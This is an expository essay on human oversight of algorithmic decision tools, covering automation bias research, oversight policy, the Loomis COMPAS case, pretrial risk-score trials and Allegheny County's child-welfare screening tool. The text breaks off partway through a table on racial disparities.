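# AI as a tool for human decision-makers: the human in the loop and its limits

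## What it means to call an AI system a tool for a human decision-maker

Banks, courts, welfare offices, hospitals and armies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help their staff make decisions about other people. This is usually called decision support. The system produces a score, a ranking or a recommendation, and a person with the formal power to decide takes it into account. In a typical case, a loan officer opens an application for a car loan. The screen shows a risk score, which estimates how likely the applicant is to fall behind on payments, next to the word "decline". The applicant's income, debts and payment history appear below. The officer reads the screen, clicks "refuse" and goes on to the next application.

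If the applicant complains, the bank will probably say that the system only gave advice, and that the officer made the decision and is therefore responsible for it. Organisations in many fields defend their use of AI in the same way. Whether that conclusion follows depends on how much the officer's own judgment contributed to the refusal, and on what makes a person responsible for an outcome.

### Formal authority and actual influence

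The officer's formal authority is the power the bank's rules give her to approve or refuse an application. Her actual influence is the difference her own assessment makes to the result. One can test for it by asking whether the same application would have had a different result with a better score, or with a different officer. If changing the score would nearly always change the result, and changing the officer hardly ever would, the score determines most decisions even though the officer signs all of them. Frequent agreement between the officer and the system does not prove this by itself, since an officer who reads every file carefully will also often agree with a good system.

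An organisation has some interest in being vague about whether an algorithm is only a tool. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) gives the example of the Austrian Public Employment Service, which uses an algorithm to help decide what support job seekers receive. The agency praises the algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics point to its limits, the agency calls it a mere "second opinion" that staff must review.

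The most common term for the officer's position is "human in the loop", meaning that no decision takes effect until a person has acted on it. With a "human on the loop", the system acts by default and a person may step in to stop or change what it does. The bank would have a human on the loop if refusals went out automatically every evening unless an officer held one back. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. An older scale of automation places a computer that acts if the person approves at level 5, and a computer that acts unless the person objects within a set time at level 6. Baum and Laux argue that the person has a different kind of causal role at level 6, because the decision takes effect even if the person does nothing.

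The same person can be in the loop for some of a system's decisions and not for others. In Baum and Laux's example of an autonomous vehicle, the driver is in the loop for lane changes because they have to confirm each one. The car picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and emergency braking happens too fast for the driver to correct. Anyone who says that a system has a human in the loop therefore needs to specify which decision they mean.

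Under Baum and Laux's definition, a person whose sign-off is mandatory is in the loop, however routine the signing has become. The term describes her place in the causal chain, not how she forms her judgment. Baum and Laux treat that as a separate question, since two people in the same position may differ in whether they reach a view independently of the system or through it. A loan officer who reads the file before she sees the system's score can serve as a second check, but one who has already seen "decline" when she reads the file may only be looking for the reasons behind it.

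In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) would drop the loop metaphor altogether. It fits the remote control of machines, where sensor readings travel to a person and the person's commands travel back, but they see no such return path in a loan decision. They use "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for claims about a human in the loop that make a product look safe without evidence of what the human does. The complaint seems fair, but the phrase "human in the loop" has spread through policy and product descriptions, and if defined narrowly it still distinguishes a gate from a switch.

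### What responsibility requires

Philosophers commonly set two conditions for holding a person morally responsible for an outcome. She must have had control over the outcome, meaning she could have brought about a different one, and she must have known, or been in a position to know, what she was doing. Baum and Laux similarly write that a person in an oversight role needs the capacities, information and authority to make that role effective.

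The officer can keep her full formal authority and still lack control or knowledge. She has little control if the bank allows her two minutes per file, or if every departure from the score requires a memo to a manager who counts them. She lacks knowledge if nobody has told her that the score ignores the applicant's new job. Control and knowledge also come in degrees, so she may share responsibility for a refusal with the people who chose the system and set her targets.

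Ignorance does not always excuse a person from responsibility. If a loan officer has an hour for each file but never opens one, she is responsible for not looking, and therefore for the refusals she would have prevented by looking. She has a much better excuse if the bank organised the work so that she could not look. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where no person meets the usual conditions for responsibility. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a system she barely controlled.

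The word "responsible" also covers more than moral responsibility. Legal liability determines who must pay compensation or bear a penalty, and employers are often liable for what their staff do, sometimes without any fault. Accountability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who is entitled to ask. Suppose a data supplier mixed up two people's records and the officer, after a proper check, refused the wrong applicant. Few would blame her, but the bank may still owe the applicant money, and somebody there owes the applicant an explanation. When an organisation says that "a human remains responsible", it could mean any of these three things, and an arrangement that secures one may not secure the others.

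### Why people miss a system's errors

The officer can fully answer for her decisions only if she can notice when the score is wrong. Research on automation gives reason to doubt that people do this well. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice with too little checking. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, note that it persists even when other information contradicts the advice. It leads to two kinds of error. A person makes an omission error when she misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the officer overlooks a forged payslip that raised no alert. She makes a commission error when she follows wrong advice, either without checking it against other information or despite information that contradicts it.

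Much of the early evidence comes from flight-simulation experiments at the University of Illinois at Chicago, which Skitka reported to NASA in *Automation*. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, and pressed buttons when a gauge went into the red or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid was not fully reliable but that the gauges and map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce an event six times and recommended a wrong response six times.

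Students with the aid responded to about 59% of the six events that it failed to announce, while students without it responded to 97% of the same events. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although a glance at the gauges or the map would have shown that each one was wrong. Only one participant followed none of them.

The aid nevertheless improved performance overall. Aided students responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events and unaided students to 83.68. Compared with the unaided group, the aided group got about eleven more events right where the aid was right and about six fewer where it was wrong. A bank in a similar position could truthfully report that its system makes officers more accurate, but it could not infer that the officers protect applicants from the system's mistakes, because the students did much worse with the aid than without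 it when the aid was wrong.

Excessive trust in the aid does not seem to explain this, since the students who used it estimated its reliability at about 82%, when the true figure was 94%. Both kinds of error were more common among students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map. This correlation among 39 people is weak evidence, but it suggests a problem for the bank's argument, which relies on a sense of responsibility that having a tool may weaken.

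A further experiment tested possible remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. A second crew member made no difference to either kind of error. Neither did an instruction that participants must verify the aid's output, or the word "Verify" next to each of its directives. Training that explained the two kinds of error and how to avoid them reduced commission errors to 2.59 out of six, from 3.84 under the ordinary training, but had no effect on omission errors. Students who take part for course credit have less at stake than loan officers, and the exact rates may not carry over to other work. However, Skitka reports that a parallel study with two-person crews of pilots also found automation bias.

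In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey report that people grow complacent about an automated task when they have several tasks at once and manual work competes for their attention. Most offices have these conditions. Green cites the same review for the finding that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and persists despite training and explicit instructions to verify.

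The difficulty is older than AI. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating industrial processes may expand the problems with human operators rather than eliminate them. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator responsible for abnormal conditions, which are the hardest part of the job. The operator spends the day monitoring, which is tiring, and gets little practice at the skills needed in an emergency. Operators of automated plants therefore need more training than before, although automation seems to reduce the need for it. Green applies the argument to prediction. An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than its staff, then asks the same staff to judge the quality of its predictions, often without being able to see how it reached them. A loan officer who has worked from scores for five years has also had less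 practice during that time at assessing applicants without them.

People can also trust algorithms too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a person, and people often forgive an algorithm's mistakes less readily than a colleague's. Other studies find that people prefer algorithmic advice, so neither tendency is a fixed trait. Green interprets the evidence, which includes work by Dietvorst and colleagues, as showing that people discount accurate recommendations and rely on inaccurate ones. If that is right, urging reviewers to trust algorithms more, or to trust them less, will not help much, because reviewers lack the ability to tell good outputs from bad ones.

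### Three kinds of rule

Lawmakers have mostly assumed that reviewers have this ability. Green surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. They are 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about two disputed families of US risk scores, one used in criminal justice and the other in child welfare. He sorted the documents by the principle each one emphasises.

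Twenty of the documents restrict "solely" automated decisions, which in data protection law are decisions taken without meaningful human involvement. The model is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and Kenya, South Africa, Brazil and others have passed similar laws. Green objects that such a rule does not cover the most contested public systems, because a person already makes the final decision in them. An agency can also get around the wording of the rule by adding a person who approves outputs without assessing the cases, known as rubber-stamping. Many of these laws let people ask for human intervention after an automated decision, but that places the burden on someone who has already been harmed and may not know of the right.

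Fourteen documents emphasise human discretion. Canada's directive on automated decisions, for instance, requires a human to make the final decision where the likely impact is high. Developers of risk scores stress that staff may override them. An override is any human decision that departs from the system's output. Green objects on empirical grounds that people who are free to override tend to do so in ways that make decisions worse, though he mentions one child welfare evaluation in which staff did correct many of a system's errors. He also criticises the Wisconsin Supreme Court for relying on judges' discretion when it allowed risk scores in sentencing.

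The remaining seven documents ask for "meaningful" human input. None of them defines the word precisely, but Green finds three recurring elements. The reviewer must have the competence and authority to disagree, must understand how the system works, and must weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on the algorithm's output. These elements come close to a workable definition, provided that the review also happens before the decision takes effect. Green doubts that they achieve what lawmakers expect. In several experiments, explanations of an algorithm's output made people trust it more even when it was wrong, and in another, transparency about the model made people worse at detecting its errors. Judges, law students and laypeople in simulated cases also gave more weight to risk, and less to other considerations, once they had seen a risk score.

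Green concludes that human oversight offers false reassurance and moves blame from the leaders and vendors who choose a system to the staff who operate it. He wants agencies to justify a system publicly before they adopt it. The evidence is less uniform than his conclusion, and much of it comes from experiments with laypeople and from American courts. Green also calls it an open question how much oversight could improve with better design. He mentions one promising technique, making people record a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion.

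### When review reduces errors

Simple arithmetic shows how demanding the reviewer's task is. Suppose a decision is yes-or-no and has a right answer, so changing an output either corrects an error or creates one. The system's accuracy, *a*, is the share of its outputs that are correct. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of the system's errors that the reviewer corrects, and the wrongful override rate, *w*, is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer changes.

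Without review the share of wrong decisions is 1 − *a*. With review it is (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*) + *aw*: the errors that the reviewer missed plus the errors that the reviewer introduced. Review therefore reduces errors only if

(1 − *a*)*c* > *aw*.

Suppose a reviewer catches 40% of the system's errors and wrongly overrides 5% of its correct outputs. The 40% figure is not too pessimistic, since the students in Skitka's first experiment resisted only about a third of the wrong instructions. The results over 1,000 cases are as follows.

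| System accuracy | Errors without review | Errors caught | Errors introduced | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 80 | 40 | 160 |
| 90% | 100 | 40 | 45 | 105 |
| 98% | 20 | 8 | 49 | 61 |

This reviewer is eight times as likely to change a wrong output as a correct one, which most people would call good judgment. Yet when the system is 90% accurate, the review adds more errors than it removes, because correct outputs are nine times as common as wrong ones. The break-even accuracy is about 89%. At 98% accuracy, the review triples the number of errors. To reduce errors at that accuracy with the same catch rate, the reviewer would have to wrongly change fewer than about eight of every 980 correct outputs.

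Counting overrides does not reveal the problem. Green notes that European and British guidance treats very frequent agreement with a system as a sign that the decisions are effectively solely automated. Yet even a perfect reviewer would agree with a 98% accurate system in 980 of 1,000 cases. The reviewer in the table looks more independent because they override the system 57 times, but 49 of those overrides are mistakes.

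Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred experimental studies, in which people and AI together performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks. Combining people and AI reduced performance when the AI alone was better and improved it otherwise.

The formula counts all errors alike, but a reviewer who catches the few disastrous ones may be worth having even if she adds many trivial ones. It also leaves out how the three quantities affect each other. A reviewer who meets an error once in fifty cases may stop looking for errors, and one who overrides more outputs to catch more errors will usually spoil more correct outputs as well. An organisation can make review more useful by sending reviewers only the cases in which the system is least reliable, because the formula depends on the system's accuracy among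 the cases under review. But the organisation needs to know *c* and *w*, which are often hard to measure; for example, a bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

### Reasons for review besides accuracy

People also want human review for reasons that the formula leaves out. The car-loan applicant may want a chance to explain that the missed payments date from two months in hospital. Green cites studies in which people saw algorithmic decisions as less fair than human ones and found evaluation by an algorithm dehumanising. A system may also omit considerations that belong in the decision. A judge deciding on pretrial release has to balance more than the risk estimated by a score, and there may be no single right answer against which to count errors. Finally, a person who loses a benefit or a loan cannot contest the decision unless somebody can explain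 the grounds for it and has the power to change it.

These are good reasons, and an organisation might accept some loss of accuracy for them. It would then have to admit this rather than present the review as a check on errors. Its reviewers would also need time to listen and permission to depart from the score. A loan officer who can only tell applicants that their score was too low gives them neither a hearing nor a reason, so in that respect they are no better off than with an automatic refusal.

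## Judges and risk scores: State v. Loomis and pretrial release

A judge is better placed than a loan officer to resist the influence of a risk score because she hears both sides, gives her reasons in public and knows that a higher court may review them. American judges receive risk scores when they sentence people and when they decide whether someone under arrest must post bail. The best-known ruling on the practice is *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), in which the Supreme Court of Wisconsin approved the use of a score at sentencing as long as it does not determine the sentence.

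### The Loomis case

Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to the lesser charges of trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The prosecution dropped the other charges on the understanding that the judge could still take them into account at sentencing.

The judge ordered a background report on Loomis, which included an assessment from COMPAS. Northpointe designed this tool to help corrections departments place, supervise and treat offenders. COMPAS uses a person's criminal file and an interview to rate the risk of reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and reoffending violently, each on a scale from one to ten. Loomis scored as high risk on all three scales. The background report included a warning that risk scores are not meant to determine how severe a sentence is or whether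 a person goes to prison. The prosecutor nevertheless cited the scores as factors in choosing the sentence.

Judge Scott Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years of confinement followed by five years of supervision. The maximum possible sentence was seventeen and a half years.

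Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that the use of the score had violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure. He said that he could not check the score's accuracy because Northpointe treats its method as a trade secret, that using the score meant judging him as a member of a group instead of as an individual, and that the score took his gender into account.

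On accuracy, the court replied that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers about his record that came with the scores, such as how often police had arrested him (twelve times). It said he could also argue that other facts showed the scores to be wrong. This right is limited, because a defendant can correct the number of arrests but cannot find out how much each arrest adds to his score.

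The court conceded that the use of group data was a problem. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections explains that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a record of failure under supervision will get a medium or high score for violence even if he has never committed a violent offence. The court relied on judges to notice such cases. It pointed out that the department expects its own staff to disagree with a tool like COMPAS about 10% of the time, and said that it expected judges to use their discretion too. It also held that including gender makes the scores more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on gender.

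The court therefore upheld the sentence. It allowed judges to consider COMPAS when they divert low-risk offenders from prison, assess whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision, or set the terms of that supervision. They may not use a score to determine whether a person goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether supervision in the community would be safe. They must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any background report that includes COMPAS scores has to state these limits, along with five warnings:

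- Northpointe has not disclosed how COMPAS weighs its factors or calculates the scores.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- Nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and risk tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
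- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections departments, not for sentencing.

These warnings give a judge reasons to doubt risk scores, but no way to tell whether a particular score is too high or too low. They also resemble the instructions to verify that made no difference in Skitka's flight-simulation experiments. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record in each case. She added that the justices had repeatedly asked both lawyers how COMPAS works and got few answers, yet the court refused to accept a brief from Northpointe. A busy trial judge is unlikely to learn more about how the tool works than the state's highest court did.

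### Can a score inform a sentence without determining it?

Green's criticism of the ruling leads to a charge of circularity. If the score never changes a sentence, there is no reason to show it to judges. If it changes some sentences, those defendants would have been sentenced differently without it, which is the effect the court prohibited.

The opinion is vulnerable to this charge. The court found no violation partly because Judge Horne had said at a later hearing that he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without COMPAS, and it concluded that he had given the scores "little or no weight". Yet it also praised COMPAS for giving judges more complete information, which is useful only if it sometimes affects their decisions. The list of permitted uses has a similar problem. A judge who diverts someone from prison because of a low score has used it to help decide whether that person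 is incarcerated, which the court prohibited. The two rules could be reconciled if low scores could help defendants but high scores could not hurt them, but the court also cited guidance that a score should be neither an aggravating nor a mitigating factor in the severity of a sentence.

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the ruling in a separate opinion. She wrote that a judge may "consider" COMPAS, meaning observe it and weigh it with other factors, but may not "rely" on it, meaning depend on it. She restated the distinction but did not explain how anyone could tell whether a judge had considered COMPAS or relied on it.

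A better reply is that a factor can make a difference in some cases without being decisive in general. A judge might, for example, send people to prison when the reasons for doing so add up to at least ten points, with up to fifteen points coming from the offence and the defendant's record and two from a high risk score. The score makes no difference to a defendant with twelve points from the offence and record, who goes to prison either way, or to one with four, who gets probation either way. A high score changes the outcome only for a defendant with eight or nine points, because the other factors have already brought him close to the threshold.

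The law usually lets a judge choose among several sentences, so the facts of such a close case may support prison without requiring it. If the court's demand for independent support means only that a reasonable judge could have chosen the sentence without the score, a judge may let the score change the choice and still comply with the ruling. The circularity charge therefore fails as a matter of logic, because it assumes that any factor that makes a difference to the sentence also determines it in the sense the court forbids.

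The reply does not help the defendant with nine points, who goes to prison when he would otherwise have gone home. Appeal courts would also struggle to tell how much a judge relied on the score. The offence and the record will nearly always offer some support for a sentence, so a judge who simply followed the score can write the same reasons as one who gave it slight weight. Judge Horne's assurance does not settle the matter, because he gave it when Loomis was challenging his sentence, and people find it hard to know what they would have decided without information they had already seen.

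Better evidence has to come from many cases. If a score informs decisions without determining them, showing it to judges should move their decisions somewhat towards what the score recommends. Defendants with the same score should receive different decisions when other relevant facts differ, and the score should matter most in close cases. The cleanest test is to give judges the score in a random selection of cases and withhold it in the rest.

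### The trial in Dane County

Researchers ran such a test in Dane County, Wisconsin, with bail decisions rather than sentences. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the first randomised trial of how risk scores affect judges in a real court. The trial used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which rates from one to six the risk that a person will miss a court date and the risk that they will commit a new crime. It also flags a risk of violent crime. The PSA uses age and eight or nine facts about criminal history, but not race or gender. A local formula then turns the scores into a recommendation. In Dane County the choice was between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets a person go free on a signed promise to return to court.

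A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and the judge received the PSA and its recommendation only in even-numbered cases. In every case, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job and family. The early results cover 1,891 first arrests. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) notes that this analysis covers only one judge, so the findings may not hold for others.

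Imai and colleagues found little overall effect. The judge granted 705 signature bonds with the PSA and 705 without it, out of almost equal numbers of cases. But *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) includes counts from the same trial that show a shift in who received the bonds.

| PSA recommendation | Judge set cash bail without seeing the PSA | Judge set cash bail after seeing the PSA |
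|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| All cases | 238 of 943 (25%) | 243 of 948 (26%) |

The judge moved towards the PSA's recommendations in both directions, and the two shifts nearly cancelled out. Disagreement with the PSA fell from 30.1% of cases to 24.5%, a drop of 5.6 percentage points with a standard error of 2.0, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Even after seeing a recommendation of cash bail, the judge declined to follow it almost half the time. This is roughly what one would expect if the score informs decisions without determining them. The result answers the circularity charge for this judge and this tool, but it cannot show whether the score changed the decision for any particular person.

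It is hard to tell whether the PSA improved decisions because, as with refused loans, nobody sees what a person given cash bail would have done on a signature bond (the "selective labels" problem). Ben-Michael and colleagues use the random assignment to get around part of this problem. On average, the two groups of cases contain the same share of people who would offend if released on a signature bond. If fewer people offend after a signature bond in one group, the judge must have imposed bail on more of the would-be offenders there. The researchers also know how many people received bail in each group, so they can work out by subtraction how the number who received it unnecessarily differs. This method gives the difference between the two groups' error rates, but not the error rate in either group.

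They found no significant improvement. People on signature bonds missed a court date in 218 of the 943 cases without the PSA and in 221 of the 948 cases with it. For new crimes the figures were 211 and 202.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated how the PSA would have done if the court had followed its recommendations. For missed court dates and violent crime, it would have made significantly more errors than the judge, whether or not the judge saw the scores. It tended to recommend cash bail for too many people who would have stayed out of trouble. On this measure, the judge's overrides did more good than harm, which is possible when a tool is often wrong. Replacing the judge with a large language model also made the decisions less accurate. The researchers used interim data and present these results as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final findings.

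The early data also show a possible new disparity between women and men. Signature bonds for women rose from 79% of cases without the PSA to 84% with it, while for men they fell from 74% to 72%. Imai and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, and the sample included just 400 women. They found no substantial effect on racial differences. The PSA does not use gender as a factor, so if the pattern for women is real, it would have to come from the scores these men and women received or from how the judge used them.

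### Utah's harsher judges

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports very different results from a newer trial of the same tool, which covered 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties. Judges decided without a hearing, after reviewing the charges, a short police affidavit and any criminal history they looked up online. For randomly selected defendants, they also saw the PSA.

In Dane County the PSA was harsher than the judge, but in Utah it was much more lenient than the judges. Seeing it made the Utah judges somewhat more lenient. Without it, they required cash bail in about 80% of the cases in which it would have recommended release without bail. With it, they required cash bail in about 72% of such cases. Judges who saw the PSA departed from its recommendation in just over half of all cases, nearly always in favor of bail.

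The rearrest figures do not settle whether the judges made many mistakes. Among cases decided without the PSA in which it would have recommended release, 9.8% of the people released without bail were arrested for a new crime within two years, compared with 14.0% of those on whom the judges imposed bail. The judges may have noticed real signs of risk in the files that the PSA missed. But bail itself can also change what people do afterwards, and the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

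Imai and colleagues argue that a judge needs to know what difference bail would make, but the usual kind of risk score estimates only what a person will do if released without it. Bail prevents crimes only by people who would offend without it but not with it, and makes no difference for those who would offend either way or not at all. It may also make some people more likely to offend, perhaps because they lose a job while they wait in jail. Two defendants can therefore have the same score even if bail would help in one case and do harm in the other.

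Whether the PSA improved decisions therefore depends partly on values. Imai and colleagues calculated the results under many assumptions about the harm of a new crime, the harm of bail and the regret of imposing bail needlessly. The more weight they gave to the harm of bail, the more often decisions made with the PSA were rated better, because the judges were harsher without it. Someone who cares mainly about preventing crime could judge the PSA less favourably from the same trial.

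### How a score changes the weight of risk

A score may change the decision-maker's values, which such calculations treat as fixed. Green and Chen tested this in an online experiment, reported in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Distort Human Decision-Making in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021). Laypeople made simulated decisions about pretrial release and government loans for home repairs. Green and Chen distinguished a score's effect on how risky participants thought a person was from its effect on how strongly that estimate influenced their decisions.

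The scores improved participants' predictions but also changed how they traded off risk against other goals, so better predictions did not simply lead to better decisions. In the pretrial cases, the scores made participants respond more strongly to increases in perceived risk, which widened the racial gap in detention. In the loan cases, participants who saw a score became more cautious and gave out less aid.

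A judge could be affected in this way even when she rejects the score. Suppose a defendant is young, has a child to look after and has a fair chance of keeping his job if he stays out of jail. If the first page gives a number for his risk of reoffending, these facts may seem less important, even to a judge who thinks the number is too high. The *Loomis* court recognised that sentencing has purposes COMPAS does not address, including retribution and deterrence. Its rule that the score may not be determinative does little to protect those purposes, because a judge can weigh every factor herself and still give risk more weight than she would have without the score. Green and Chen's participants were not judges, however, and their decisions did not affect anyone's liberty, so the size of the effect in court remains uncertain.

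### What overrides add

Green describes how officials such as judges and social workers, whether or not they use algorithms, face conflicting demands to treat like cases alike and to respond to each person's circumstances. Discretion helps them respond to individual circumstances, but often makes their treatment of like cases less consistent. In Kentucky, for example, a 2011 law required judges to consider a risk score in bail decisions and made release without money bail the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants, but judges could depart from that default.

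In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson found that judges changed their bail practices markedly at first after the law, but pretrial release rose only slightly, and the changes wore off as judges returned to their old habits. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Alex Albright found that judges were more likely to override the default for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. Judges in counties with a larger white population also followed the new default more often, which widened the racial gap across the state. Both studies rely on observational data rather than a randomised trial, so other differences between years, counties or defendants may explain some of their findings. Still, excessive deference is unlikely to explain a gap that arose where judges departed from the recommendation.

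A judge's departure from the score can be justified. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied felony sentencing in Virginia in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*. Judges there gave longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter ones to those with lower scores, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. This was partly because judges were lenient towards young defendants, whose age raises their scores. Many people think that the young deserve less blame for what they do, and a judge who shares that view has a good reason to override the score, even though her decision will look like an error if only new crimes are counted.

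Bail decisions depend more on prediction, so it is fairer to judge overrides of bail recommendations by their accuracy. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2025), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that most of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while a small minority did better. The early results from Dane County, which seem to conflict with this finding, concern a different tool and a single judge, who may be one of the few who override well. Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, also corrected many of a system's errors.

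Courts would therefore need to examine the cases where judges override a recommendation as well as those where they follow it. They could record each override, the judge's reason for it and the defendant's race, and then compare outcomes for similar defendants. The warnings that the Wisconsin court required all guard against giving a score too much weight, so they would not have alerted a Kentucky judge that she was overriding recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

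## Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County

Many bail judges made worse decisions when they overrode risk scores, but people can also correct a score's mistakes. The strongest evidence for this comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. Since August 2016, staff at the county's child-welfare hotline have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) to help decide which reports to investigate. For more than a year, a technical fault made the tool show some wrong scores, and researchers later checked whether the staff had followed them.

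### From the call to the decision

A report may come from a teacher, a doctor, a relative or an anonymous caller. Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate allegations of abuse, so the score plays no part in those decisions. Most other reports allege neglect, and for these a hotline worker, called a screener, recommends whether to investigate. The screener has the caller's account and can search the county's data warehouse for everyone named in the report. The warehouse holds records of past child-welfare cases, arrests and use of public services. Before the tool, the county gave screeners little guidance on how to use these records and could not tell whether screeners had read them (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*). The intake office makes more than 80 decisions a day (Allegheny County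 Department of Human Services, 2024), so nobody can study every file in depth.

The tool turns these records into a score. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes the first version, which combined two models. One estimated how likely a child was to enter foster care within two years if the county investigated. The other estimated how likely someone was to report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. Each model gave each child a score from 1 to 20, and the screen showed only the highest of these scores. If one child scored 1 and 15 and her brother scored 10 and 3, the screener saw a 15.

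According to Cheng and colleagues, the screener gathered information and made a recommendation before running the tool, then passed the report to a supervisor, who made the final decision. Green calls this order promising. If any child's foster-care score was 18 or more, the screen labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in", meaning that the county should investigate. A supervisor could still decline to investigate after documenting the reasons.

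### When the tool showed wrong scores

The fault affected the data used to calculate the score. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool could treat a person with a long record as someone with none. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that staff had seen with scores recalculated later from the proper data. The comparison covered 11,802 reports on which staff had a real choice. Most of the recalculated scores were the same as the originals or close to them. Some of the differences were not caused by the fault but by other things, such as a change in who the file named as the alleged perpetrator.

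Staff did pay attention to the tool. Among reports whose recalculated scores qualified them for the mandatory label, staff investigated 58% before the tool was introduced and 71% afterward, while the share of all reports they investigated stayed at around 45%. But their decisions matched the recalculated scores better than the scores shown on their screens.

| What the screen showed | Reports | Share investigated |
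|---|---|---|
| Score of 11 to 15 | Score too low | almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | Score correct or too high | around 30% |
| Mandatory label | All | 66% |
| Mandatory label | Label shown by mistake | 57% |

Staff were very good at catching scores that were too low. They investigated reports that should have had the mandatory label at about the same rate whatever the screen showed, even when the foster-care score was more than 12 points too low. The students in Skitka's flight simulator, by contrast, missed many events that their aid did not flag.

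Screeners caught fewer scores that were too high than scores that were too low. When the mandatory label appeared by mistake, they still investigated 57% of the reports. Below the highest scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no comparably clear sign that screeners discounted inflated scores. Human review therefore gave less protection to a family the tool wrongly rated as risky than to a child whose risk it underestimated.

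The figures also allow a rough estimate of how well staff told right labels from wrong ones. Staff rejected 43% of the mistaken labels and about 29% of the deserved ones. Assuming the recalculated label was always the right answer, overrides at these rates would reduce errors only if more than about 40% of the labels were wrong. But a deserved label does not always make an investigation worthwhile. The label is based on a prediction about foster care, and the county expects staff to consider other things too, such as whether it has just investigated the same family.

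De-Arteaga and colleagues plausibly suggest that the staff succeeded because the fault changed the score but not the underlying records, which the screeners could still read in the data system. The screeners had also heard the call. The experiment therefore shows that people can avoid being misled by a score based on wrong data when they can see the right data, but not that they can predict a child's future better than a properly calculated score.

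The evidence also does not show that anyone noticed the errors. A screener who decides before looking at the score, and sticks to that decision, will seem to correct wrong scores. Some of the tool's influence may also have been indirect. Staff investigated reports that warranted it more often than before 2016, even when the displayed score was low, so the displayed score cannot explain the whole increase. Perhaps they learned from using the tool which kinds of records to take seriously.

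The investigators' findings support the screeners' choices. Among the investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county later provided services in more than half of those whose score was too low, but in only 15% of the others. According to the county, investigators never see the score, so the score itself cannot have influenced them.

### Racial disparity under the tool and under the workers

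Cheng and colleagues compared staff decisions from 2016 to 2018 with what would have happened if decisions had been based on the tool's score alone, assuming that every child with a score of 15 or more would have been investigated. They reported that the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated would have been 20 percentage points using the score alone, compared with 9 under the staff's decisions.

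The county then supplied better data, and *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the calculations with it. The main finding held, but all the numbers changed.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
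| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
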